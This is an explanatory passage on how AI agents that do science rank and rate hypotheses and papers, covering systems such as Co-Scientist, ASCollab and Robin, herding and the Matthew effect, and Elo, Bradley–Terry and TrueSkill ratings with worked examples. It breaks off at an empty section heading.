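# Reputation and ranking among AI agents that do science

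## What does it mean for AI agents to have a reputation or a rank?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, and often with tools, a memory or a role. Researchers have begun to build systems in which many agents do science together. Some agents propose hypotheses or write papers, while others review and rank that work, and the verdicts shape what the agents do next. The verdicts usually come from judges, which are language models that score a piece of work or choose the better of two. A system that stores these verdicts and shows them to later agents has the basic parts of a reputation system. In human science, reputation helps readers find good work, but it also directs attention to people who already get plenty of it. It is unclear whether AI agents will repeat that pattern. Many agents are copies of one model, so agreement among them is harder to interpret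 than agreement among people.

Most of the parts appear in ASCollab, a cancer research system that Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) present in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*. Its sixteen agents all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o but differ in expertise and working style. They receive molecular and clinical data on three cancers and are told to find something new, well supported and significant, but are not given a research question. In each round, every agent searches earlier work, writes and runs analysis code, can invite collaborators, and submits a report with its code.

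The system then searches a registry of agents for two reviewers whose expertise fits the report. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. The reviewers score the report from 1 to 4 on support, soundness, significance and originality. A separate judge compares related reports in small tournaments and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The best half of the round's reports enter a shared archive, where any agent can find and cite them. The registry adds acceptances and citations to the authors' public profiles before the next round begins, and Liu and colleagues ran forty rounds in all.

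### Ideas, papers and agents

Standing is any visible record of past judgements, such as a rating, a citation count, a popularity count or a track record. Ideas and papers can have standing, and so can an agent that persists from one round to the next.

Many current systems rank only ideas or papers, not the agents that produce them. Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, rates hypotheses. *EvoScientist* (2026) runs a tournament that compares ideas on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. It also records which research directions worked or failed, so past success shapes later rounds, but no agent gets credit for that success. *EvoSci* (2026) combines a five-round ranking of ideas with simulated conference reviews. On *aiXiv* (2025), a publishing platform for AI-generated research, reviewer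 agents and a meta-reviewer score each submission, and the score applies only to that submission. Agents in systems like these have jobs (generator, reviewer, ranker) but no track record, so an agent that proposes the winning hypothesis doesn't gain any reputation from it.

Reputation is standing that attaches to a persistent agent or group of agents. It requires a stable identity and a record that others can look up, which ASCollab's registry provides. A few newer designs go further:

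- Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a population in which a few hundred persistent "principal investigators" compete for computing time and build up records of project success. They note that most existing systems organise one project at a time.
- Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, present Beach.science, an open platform that gives more computing resources to agents that show scientific progress.
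- Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, proposes a publishing system where every agent has its own h-index. For human authors, that is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Traxia is a design, without results so far.

The largest public record of persistent agents comes from outside science. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and gives each account a cumulative score called karma. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and follower counts, and interprets it as agents preferring to follow those with proven records. The correlation doesn't establish this preference, because it accounts for under a fifth of the variation and would also appear if having followers brought in votes. Treating Moltbook as a society of agents is also a problem because,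 as Weidener and colleagues recount, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) borrows a sociological definition of a status hierarchy as a ranking by the respect that others give. The ranking can be formal, with titles and reporting lines, or it can develop informally through interaction. Respect is hard to observe in a language model, so a more practical test is whether others act on the ranking, by deferring to higher-ranked agents or giving them more resources. An agent defers when it moves its own judgement towards another agent's because of who that agent is said to be. A public record of agents is not enough to make a status hierarchy, since a leaderboard that nobody consults fails this test. A ranked list of hypotheses also fails it.

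ASCollab is a borderline case. Its agents can see one another's records when they look for collaborators, but reviewers do not know whose work they are scoring. Over time, strong collaborations formed around one agent, agent_013. Agent_013 may have been gaining status, or other agents may just as well have needed its expertise. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

### Four ways for a hundred agents to agree

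Suppose a hundred agents, one after another, each choose one paper to read, and all choose paper A. Quite different processes could have produced this result.

**Shared preference** is agreement without influence. For example, a hundred copies of one model read the same abstracts in isolation, and each picks A because that model favours A. Liu and colleagues saw something close to this when they cut their sixteen agents off from the registry and the archive. Almost half of the findings they examined overlapped substantially. The best 25 findings from the connected agents contained no duplicates, and a cancer expert rated them as more novel and of higher quality. Access to one another's work made those agents less alike, presumably because they could see what others had already done. But the comparison removed the archive, the registry and collaboration at once, so it does not isolate the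 effect of reputation.

**Herding** means choosing something more often than one would alone, because others chose it. The agents see a counter beside each paper. Half of them would have picked B on their own, but they pick A because it has the higher count.

An **informational cascade** is herding in which each agent reasonably ignores its own evidence. Economists modelled the process in 1992. Suppose agents choose in turn between papers A and B, and each sees the earlier picks and gets a private hint about which paper is better. The hint is right two times in three, and agents settle ties by trusting their own hint. Agents 1 and 2 both get hints favouring A, so they pick A. Agent 3's hint favours B, but it can infer two hints for A from the earlier picks, so it picks A as well. Agent 4 learns nothing from agent 3's pick, which would have been A with either hint, so it and every later agent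 face the same choice as agent 3. In this model, the crowd ends up on the worse paper one time in five. A single agent errs more often, one time in three, but a majority vote over a hundred independent hints would almost never be wrong, because it would use all the hints, while the cascade ignores nearly all of them.

**Cumulative advantage** is a process in which early success raises the chance of later success, regardless of merit. For example, the agents might find papers with a search tool that lists the most-selected papers first, and each might take the first suitable result. One arbitrary early pick would put A at the top, and the tool would then show A first to every other agent. The ordering rule alone produces this effect, because the agents neither know nor care what the others chose.

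The final tally is the same in every case, so identifying the cause requires changing the process. Hiding the counters stops the herding and the cascade, and shuffling the search results stops the library from adding to a lucky early lead. A lead that comes from shared preference remains after both changes. Another test is to rerun the process from zero with fresh agents. A should win again if the agents share a preference for it, but B might win if A's early lead was luck. Real cases will usually have more than one cause. For example, a shared preference can give A an early lead, which a visible counter then enlarges.

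### Measuring concentration and divergence

Two numbers make these comparisons precise. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally one community spreads its attention. For $P$ papers with selection counts $c_1, \dots, c_P$ and a total of $C$ selections,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |c_i - c_j|}{2PC}.$$

If four papers receive 10, 0, 0 and 0 selections, the first differs from each of the other three by 10. The double sum counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 60. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 10 = 80, and the Gini is 0.75. With 3, 3, 2 and 2 selections, four pairs differ by 1, so the numerator is 8 and the Gini is 0.1. Complete equality gives 0. The maximum for $P$ papers is $(P-1)/P$, so when one paper receives every selection, the Gini is 0.75 among four papers and 0.99 among a hundred.

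Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, applied the measure to Moltbook's first twelve days. The Gini across accounts was 0.601 for posting and 0.992 for upvotes, so attention was far more concentrated than output. Accounts that arrived early also had many more upvotes. This could reflect cumulative advantage, but the comparison does not correct for the longer time those accounts had to collect votes. Moltbook also has only one history, which cannot show whether the same accounts would have risen in another.

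Comparing histories calls for total variation, which measures how far two communities differ in where their attention goes. Convert each community's counts into shares, $s_i$ in one and $t_i$ in the other, and halve the summed absolute differences:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} |s_i - t_i|.$$

If one community's shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the other's are (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), the absolute differences sum to 1 and the total variation is 0.5. Half of one community's selections would have to move to match the other's. Both communities have a Gini of 0.5, so the Gini alone could not distinguish them.

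Any two communities differ a little by chance, so the total variation between them needs to be compared with a baseline from communities that choose without social information. High concentration with divergence above that baseline suggests that early history mattered. High concentration with little divergence suggests a shared taste, but it does not rule out social influence, because visible counts may have reinforced a favourite that every community would have had anyway.

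### The Music Lab experiment

The standard design for separating taste from influence comes from Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruits from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The website assigned each visitor at random to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of bands and songs, while those in the worlds also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero, so the worlds were in effect eight reruns of the same history.

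Each of the two experiments had roughly 700 people per social world and 1,400 in the independent group. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, and people in the social worlds saw the most-downloaded songs at the top.

Inequality rose with social information. In both experiments, all eight social worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the independent group, and the figures were higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1. Unpredictability also rose, which Salganik and colleagues measured as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. This equals twice the total variation divided by the number of songs. For a baseline, they split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and compared the halves. The social worlds differed from one another more than those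 halves did, and the gap was larger in experiment 2.

The independent group's downloads also served as a measure of quality, meaning what this population liked when nobody could see anyone else's choices. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone who saw only one of the worlds would have found clear hits there and might well have attributed their success to the quality of the songs.

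The change from experiment 1 to experiment 2 is harder to interpret than the basic comparison. Salganik and colleagues treat the sorted column as a stronger social signal, but sorting also puts popular songs where people look first, so herding and cumulative advantage increased at the same time. The share of female participants also rose from 36 per cent to 74 per cent, although the researchers doubted that this mattered much. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested false popularity directly by inverting the true popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

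The design carries over easily to AI agents. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) reran it with agents choosing economics papers. The main caveat is that copies of one model may agree strongly at baseline, before they see a count, whereas teenagers have different tastes.

### Merton and the Matthew effect

Songs in Music Lab accumulated standing, but no person in it had a reputation. The classic account of reputation in science is Merton (1968), *The Matthew Effect in Science*. The sociologist Robert Merton drew largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that well-known scientists receive disproportionate credit for their contributions, while unknown scientists receive too little for comparable work. One physics laureate said that the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people". The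 effect is named after the Gospel of Matthew, where whoever has receives more. Merton found it mainly in joint papers by authors of unequal fame and in discoveries that several people made independently.

Merton argued that reputation leads to unfair credit and also affects what scientists read. Chemists at the time read about 0.5 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, and in a study of psychologists the author's identity drove between 15 and 23 per cent of choices about what to read. Readers with too much literature to cover use a known name as a cue, and Merton thought this could help science by bringing important work to notice quickly. The effect can also reinforce itself, because readers study a famous author's paper more carefully and so get more out of it. Merton recalled that a British Association committee rejected a manuscript that had arrived without Lord Rayleigh's name,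 then found merit in it once it learned who the author was.

Resources follow the same pattern. Under what Merton called the principle of cumulative advantage, centres that have already shown excellence receive far more research money and attract more of the promising students. Six American universities produced 22 per cent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of the PhDs who went on to win Nobel prizes. These figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, since the six may also have selected the most able students. Merton acknowledged that some of the evidence was thin, and wrote that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees favoured eminent authors.

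For AI agents, the effects on attention and resources matter more than fairness. An agent has no career to damage, but a system that reads its highly rated agents first, or gives them more computing time, could lose good work from the rest. Merton also pointed to a loss that occurs even when the judges make no mistakes. The French Academy had only forty seats, so someone as good as the members was always left out, in "the 41st chair". ASCollab has the same problem because it accepts half of its reports in every round, regardless of their overall quality.

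## How does a tournament turn pairwise judgements into a ranking?

ASCollab scores its reports and accepts the best half. Google's Co-Scientist keeps a growing pool of hypotheses and ranks them. A judge compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one, and a formula converts the verdicts into ratings. The judge doesn't need an absolute scale of quality. The drawback is that a hypothesis's rating depends on which others it has been compared with and how often, and sometimes on the order of the comparisons.

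### A run of Co-Scientist

A Co-Scientist run starts when a scientist enters a research goal, which can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of finding a new mechanism behind ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Co-Scientist turns the goal into a list of preferences and criteria, such as novelty and feasibility. A Supervisor agent then assigns tasks to six kinds of specialised agent. Each kind has different instructions, but all of them ran on Gemini 2.0 in the published work.

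1. The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers, simulates debates between experts, and looks for chains of testable assumptions that could lead to a discovery.
2. The Reflection agent reviews them. A quick review without any search removes hypotheses that are plainly flawed or already known. The survivors get a full review with a literature search, and a deeper check splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and evaluates each one separately.
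3. The Ranking agent runs the tournament.
4. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates and to arrange matches.
5. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones.
6. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and tournament debates, and its summary goes into the other agents' prompts. At the end of the run it also writes an overview for the scientist.

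These steps overlap. New hypotheses keep arriving while matches between older ones are still running, and the scientist can add reviews or enter their own hypotheses in the tournament.

Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. To compare two top-ranked hypotheses, the Ranking agent simulates a scientific debate over several turns and then picks a winner. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn, which takes less compute. The agent is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritizes new and top-ranked ones.

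The version that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 keeps the basic design of the 2025 preprint but adds ablation tests, which remove or replace one component at a time. In one of these tests, the debate prompt ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison prompt did. It also reduced position bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the prompt. This suggests that the simple comparisons near the bottom of the table are less reliable than the debates near the top.

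To test how much a review depends on search, Gottweis and colleagues ran another ablation in which they gave the Reflection agent ideas that other researchers had already published, which should score low on novelty. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, the documentation for the commercial product, describes the same six agents and an Elo-based tournament.

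### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system for chess. Before a match, the formula predicts each side's expected score from the gap between their ratings. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

With no draws, this is A's predicted chance of winning. After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from the prediction:

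$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ limits how many points a rating can change in one match. Suppose $K = 32$ and a new hypothesis rated 1200 meets one rated 1400. The newcomer's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{0.5})$, or about 24 per cent. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76 ≈ 24 points, and the two ratings become about 1224 and 1376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because its expected score was already low.

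If the newcomer wins 24 per cent of such matches, its gains and losses cancel out on average and the 200-point gap is about right. If it wins more often, its rating rises until its predicted win rate matches its actual one. A larger $K$ speeds this up but also gives more weight to each verdict, including the wrong ones.

In the example, the winner gained as many points as the loser lost. This holds whenever both sides have the same $K$, because their actual scores add up to 1 and so do their expected scores. If their $K$ values differ, the gain and loss differ too. If the newcomer had $K = 64$ so that its rating could adjust quickly, and its opponent still had 32, the newcomer would gain about 49 points and the opponent would lose about 24, adding about 24 points to the pool.

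If every hypothesis starts at 1200 and shares the same $K$, the mean rating of the pool stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. (Deleting low-rated hypotheses would raise the mean of the rest.) So a rating has no absolute meaning. A hypothesis at 1400 should beat one at 1200 from the same pool about 76 per cent of the time, but a pool of only bad ideas could also have a leader at 1400. Gottweis and colleagues use rising ratings during a run as a sign of improving quality. This requires the judges' preferences to track quality.

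The preference for matching similar hypotheses also makes comparisons within a single pool harder. Suppose half of the ALS hypotheses concern the nuclear pore, half concern inflammation, and the two groups are never matched against each other. Each group would have a mean rating of 1200, and the best idea in the weaker group could have the same rating as the best idea in the stronger one. Co-Scientist's rule only makes matches between similar hypotheses more likely, so points can still move between groups. But differences between the groups take longer to show up in the ratings when there are fewer matches across them.

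### The Bradley–Terry model

An Elo rating is a running estimate, which the system adjusts after every match and never revisits. The Bradley–Terry model uses nearly the same assumptions but estimates all the strengths together, from all the results. It gives each item $i$ a strength $\beta_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

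This is Elo's curve on a different scale, where 400 Elo points correspond to a difference in strength of about 2.3. If $W_{ij}$ is the number of times that $i$ beat $j$, the usual method chooses the strengths that maximise the log-likelihood

$$\log L = \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} \log P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

The method searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) applies it to research papers, with several GPT-4o mini agents as the judges.

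The model can also compare items that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B in three matches out of four, and B beats C in three out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The model multiplies these to get odds of 9 to 1, so it predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten.

The order of the matches affects Elo ratings but not a Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose A and B start level and play ten matches, with A winning the first five and B the last five. Bradley–Terry gives them equal strengths. With $K = 32$, Elo puts B about 50 points ahead, because B's wins are more recent and B got more points for beating an opponent that was by then the favourite. Giving recent results more weight is reasonable for chess players, who improve and decline. A hypothesis is a fixed text, so its recent results are no more informative than its early ones, unless the reviews or the judge's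 instructions have changed.

Bradley–Terry gives no finite strength estimate for a hypothesis that has won every match, because a higher strength always makes an unbeaten record more probable. In practice the fit needs an added assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. The number of matches in a full round robin also grows quickly. Ranking $N$ hypotheses this way takes $N(N-1)/2$ matches, which is 45 for ten hypotheses and 2,016 for sixty-four.

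A judge with position bias will distort either system, but a Bradley–Terry fit can include a correction. *BioDisco* (2025), which compares versions of a system for generating biomedical hypotheses, adds a term $\alpha$ for the advantage of a given position:

$$\log \text{odds}(i \text{ beats } j) = \alpha + \beta_i - \beta_j.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ works like home advantage in football. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and two items are equally good, the one in the favoured position wins about 60 per cent of the time, and the model attributes the extra wins to position rather than quality. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) takes a simpler approach and runs every comparison in both orders before fitting the model, which doubles the number of calls to the judge.

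Neither correction helps if the judge's preferences are circular. A judge might prefer A to B because A is more novel, B to C because B is more feasible, and C to A because C is easier to test. If A, B and C each get a single strength, no choice of strengths can reproduce all three preferences. Elo has the same weakness. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations but consider it a good proxy for relative rank.

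### TrueSkill and the place of newcomers

A hypothesis that has just entered at 1200 and one that has played fifty matches and ended up at 1200 look the same in an Elo table. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed to match players in online games, keeps them apart. It stores an estimated strength $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each item. It also assumes that performance in any one match varies randomly around true strength, by an amount $\delta$. The chance that A beats B is then

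$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi(t), \qquad t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}, \qquad c^2 = 2\delta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\phi$, below, is its density. If A wins and draws are impossible, the updates are

$$\mu_A' = \mu_A + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_B' = \mu_B - \frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v, \qquad v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}.$$

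The factor $v$ is larger when the result is more surprising, much like $S_A - E_A$ in Elo. The multiplier in front of it depends on the item's own uncertainty, so a newcomer moves a long way after one match while a well-tested item hardly moves. In effect each item has its own $K$, and TrueSkill does not keep the pool's mean fixed. Both uncertainties also shrink after the match. For A,

$$\sigma_A'^2 = \sigma_A^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c^2}\,v(v + t)\right),$$

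and B's uncertainty follows the same formula with $\sigma_B$ in place of $\sigma_A$.

TrueSkill leaderboards often rank items by a cautious lower bound, $\mu - 3\sigma$, rather than by $\mu$. With the standard settings, a newcomer has a $\mu$ of 25 and a $\sigma$ of 25/3, so its lower bound is 0. An established item with the same $\mu$ but a $\sigma$ of 1.5 after many matches has a lower bound of 20.5. Although the best estimate of their strength is the same, the newcomer starts at the bottom of the table, and only items that have done badly can rank below it.

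The lower bound protects well against lucky streaks. With $\delta$ at its standard value of 25/6, a newcomer that wins its first three matches, each against an opponent with the same record, sees its $\mu$ rise to about 35.7. Its lower bound is only 19.0, so it still ranks below the well-tested average item.

The low starting place does little harm if newcomers get plenty of matches anyway. But if agents read only the top of the table, or if only high-ranked items get matches, a good newcomer could stay at the bottom because nobody has tested it. Project APE, which runs tournaments for AI-written economics papers, uses TrueSkill, while Co-Scientist uses Elo and starts every newcomer at the average.

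### Where a rating feeds back

A hypothesis's rating in Co-Scientist also influences which hypotheses the system writes next. The Evolution agent works mainly from the highest-rated ones. It looks for weaknesses in one of them and searches the literature for ways to fix them, or it combines the best parts of several into a new hypothesis. A high-ranked hypothesis can therefore lead to many new ones, while one at the bottom will probably lead to none.

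The Meta-review agent spreads success less directly. It summarises the reviews and debates, and the summary goes into the prompts of all the other agents, without retraining the model. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of an ALS drug that may be unable to cross from the blood into the brain. Perhaps 90 per cent of reviews would mention the problem, and after the meta-review every later review should check for it. The Meta-review agent also turns the leading hypotheses into a research overview, which the Generation agent reads before it writes more hypotheses.

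The Supervisor also has something close to a track record for the agents themselves. It keeps statistics on how well different methods of producing hypotheses are working, for example whether new ideas from the Generation agent do better than refinements from the Evolution agent. It uses these statistics when deciding which agents to run next. No individual agent builds a reputation this way, but a type of agent whose hypotheses do well can get more computing time.

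Several features of the design work against early leaders taking over:

- The Evolution agent adds new hypotheses without changing or replacing old ones. A bad revision can't destroy a good original.
- A descendant doesn't inherit its parent's rating. It starts at 1200 and has to win its own matches.
- Newcomers get priority in matchmaking, so they don't have to wait for the leaders to finish playing.
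- Some of the Evolution agent's prompts ask for ideas that move away from existing hypotheses, and one of the Generation agent's strategies is to look for unexplored areas.
- The Generation agent uses the meta-review's feedback selectively, to avoid fitting its ideas too closely to past criticism.

These features address some causes of convergence better than others. Starting descendants at 1200 keeps them from inheriting an ancestor's score, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias in the judge. Suppose the judge tends to prefer hypotheses that name a specific protein, whether or not they are better. Those hypotheses will win, the Meta-review agent may report the pattern, and the Generation agent may then write more of them. The pool would become more uniform even if no agent copied another because of its rank. The cause would be the judge's preference, which the generator probably shares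 because it runs on the same model, and the feedback loop would strengthen it.

Gottweis and colleagues list homogenised research directions among the risks of using such systems widely. The ablations they summarise mostly measure accuracy and quality, so they don't show how much variety the safeguards preserve. They do show that the meta-review slightly improves the reviews' AUC, the chance that a review scores a correct solution above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC rose from 0.521 to 0.597 on a data set built for the test, and from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Current models would probably do better than the Gemini 2.0 models behind these figures, but with reviews at this level, chance still has a large effect on which solution scores higher.

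### What luck alone can do

If 64 hypotheses are all equally good, every verdict is a coin toss. With three matches each, a hypothesis has a one in eight chance of winning them all and the same chance of losing them all, so about 8 of the 64 will have a perfect record and about 8 will have lost every match.

If each match is between hypotheses with equal ratings and $K$ is 32, every win is worth 16 points. The 8 hypotheses that win every match end at 1248, and the 8 that lose every match end at 1152. The Elo formula gives a hypothesis from the top group a 63 per cent chance of beating one from the bottom group, but the true chance is 50 per cent. A reader would probably also find reasons for the winners' success, since the Ranking agent gives a rationale with its rankings.

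Elo ratings never settle completely, even after many matches, because they keep reacting to each new result. With $K = 32$ and random pairings, chance alone keeps the ratings of equally good hypotheses spread out with a standard deviation of a little over 50 points, however long the tournament runs. At any moment the leader of the 64 would typically have a rating around 1325, although the leader would keep changing. A smaller $K$ reduces the spread but makes the ratings slower to respond to real differences. A Bradley–Terry fit exaggerates short lucky streaks, but its errors keep shrinking as results accumulate. After a hundred matches per hypothesis, the spread from luck would be down to about 35 points.

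Luck in the ratings matters more when they determine which hypotheses are developed further than when the scientist only reads them at the end. Suppose the Evolution agent takes the 8 lucky leaders and writes three variants of each. The leaders and their variants now make up 32 of the 88 hypotheses in the pool, so their share has grown from an eighth to more than a third. Each variant starts at 1200 and gets no points from its parent, but each lucky family has four entries in the next round, while every other hypothesis has one. This is cumulative advantage, and it would happen even if the judge never saw a rating.

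If the hypotheses really are equally good, only variety is lost. The loss is greater if one of them is better than the rest but starts badly. A hypothesis that wins 60 per cent of its matches will still lose its first three about 6 per cent of the time.

Co-Scientist's matchmaking is better at demoting bad hypotheses that rose by luck than at raising good ones that fell through bad luck. A lucky leader gets more matches, with full debates, so its rating tends to fall back. In the example above, its lead would halve after about fifteen more matches against average opponents. An unlucky hypothesis near the bottom gets only single-turn comparisons, and it has no priority for matches once it is no longer new. This may be a sensible use of limited computing time, since a scientist will follow up only a few hypotheses, but it gives early results a lasting influence.

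### Robin's ranking

Robin, an AI science system from the research organisation FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Co-Scientist, according to Nature Asia. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin* how it searched for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin first reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test that could measure a drug's effect. A judge compared reports on the ten options in pairs, and Robin based the rest of its search on the top-ranked one. It then proposed 30 existing drugs, wrote a report on each, and ranked the drugs in the same way. The judge considered the scientific rationale, the pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies.

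Robin uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model and doesn't keep running ratings. With 25 or fewer candidates, it compares every pair, so the ranking doesn't depend on which candidates happen to be matched, as it does with Co-Scientist's selective matchmaking. An unreliable judge can still produce a wrong order.

Co-Scientist and Robin differ more in what happens after the ranking. Co-Scientist uses leading hypotheses to generate new ones, which then face the same kind of judge. With Robin, researchers tested the top five drug candidates in the laboratory, and the results informed the next round of proposals. A drug that ranked high by luck would take one of the five places, but it would have to work on real cells before it could influence what came next. The choice of laboratory test had less protection against error, because only the top-ranked of the ten options went forward. A mistake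 at that stage would have affected every drug that Robin proposed afterwards.

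## Does a high rank from AI judges mean better science?

Researchers tested Robin's top-ranked drugs on real cells, so the results could show that the judge was wrong. Most AI rankings are never tested this way. To find out whether a ranking tracks quality, researchers need a measure that the judge did not produce, such as an answer key, later citations or expert opinion. Answer keys exist only for settled questions, citations partly reflect fame, and experts disagree. But these measures can reveal an error that the judge makes every time, which asking the same judge again can't.

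### Co-Scientist's own tests

In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested Co-Scientist's output in four ways. Two tests used an outside measure of success, and the other two used the Elo ratings themselves.

The most objective test used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The researchers gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, had it produce and rate answers, and grouped the answers into bands of 50 Elo points. Answers in higher bands were correct more often. Because easy questions might have filled the top bands, the researchers also had plain Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times to measure how hard the questions in each band were. Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was correct for 78.4 per cent of the questions.

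The judge never saw the answer key, so this is evidence that the ratings are related to correctness. It is harder to say how much the ranking added. If 75 per cent of all the answers were correct, for example, picking one at random would do nearly as well as picking the top-rated one. Exam questions also differ from research because experts already know the one right answer to each, whereas nobody can look up whether a new ALS hypothesis is true.

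The next test followed 203 research goals, most of them biomedical. Gottweis and colleagues split the hypotheses for each goal into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. Both the best rating and the average rating of the top ten hypotheses rose over time. This result includes no evidence from outside the system. The judge's verdicts produced the ratings and, through the meta-review, also shaped the later hypotheses. The ratings could therefore have risen because the science got better or only because the hypotheses came to suit the judge.

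The third test has the same weakness. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned a higher Elo rating than those guesses and the answers of five other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Gottweis and colleagues warn that this metric "may favour results with attributes that do not necessarily align with scientists' preferences", or with quality or accuracy. An expert's brief but correct guess could lose to a long proposal full of references.

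For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts compared Co-Scientist with three other models. They gave it an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, and average scores out of 5 of 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. These were the best averages of the four systems, but the lead was small. If the experts had ranked at random, each system's expected average rank would be 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance would typically shift that average by about 0.34. The experts' preferences lean the same way as the Elo ratings, but the evidence is weak. Gottweis and colleagues call for larger studies.

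The laboratory results are better evidence that Co-Scientist can produce good hypotheses. Several of its drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory. But these experiments hardly test the ranking, because experts guided the work and chose what to test. To select the first leukaemia candidates, the team combined Co-Scientist's review scores with a database of genes that cancer cells depend on, and oncologists chose from the resulting list. Testing the ranking would also require laboratory experiments on low-rated hypotheses, to see whether they fail more often.

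### Ranking papers by their future citations

Conference papers allow a larger test, because the ranking can be checked against their later citations. *From Replication to Redesign* applied the Bradley–Terry model to 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, read two papers at a time and chose one, as if it were a senior member of the conference committee with one place to give. The three million comparisons cost about $1,350. The researchers then counted the top-ranked papers as accepted.

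The papers accepted by comparison averaged 20.00 citations, while those accepted by human reviewers averaged 19.36 and a random selection would have averaged 8.56. When GPT-4o mini scored papers one at a time instead, its selection averaged only 11.41, because it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 out of 10. With about a thousand comparisons, the ranking was little better than random, and the gains from adding more slowed only after a hundred thousand.

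Citations are an imperfect measure of scientific quality, and they can make AI judges look worse or better than they are. Acceptance at a conference brings a paper readers, which gave the human selection an advantage, but the AI selection still matched it. Citations also partly follow reputation. If famous laboratories get more citations for equally good work, as Merton's account suggests, a judge that prefers their papers will look accurate.

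The AI and human selections overlapped less than the citation averages suggest. GPT-4o mini accepted 41 per cent of the papers that the human reviewers accepted. The researchers compare this with an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, another machine learning conference, where a second human committee accepted 48 per cent of the first committee's choices. But chance alone would produce more agreement at ICLR, which accepted 31 per cent of submissions, than at NeurIPS, which accepted about a quarter. A random selection at each conference would have included those same shares of the human choices.

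Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If both selectors accept the same share $p$ of papers, and a share $a$ of one's choices also appear among the other's, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a - p}{1 - p}.$$

By this measure, agreement is 0.14 between GPT-4o mini and the human reviewers and roughly 0.3, about twice as high, between the two human committees. The AI ranking also rejected 41 of the 86 papers that human reviewers had chosen for oral presentation, the conference's highest honour.

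### What the AI ranking preferred

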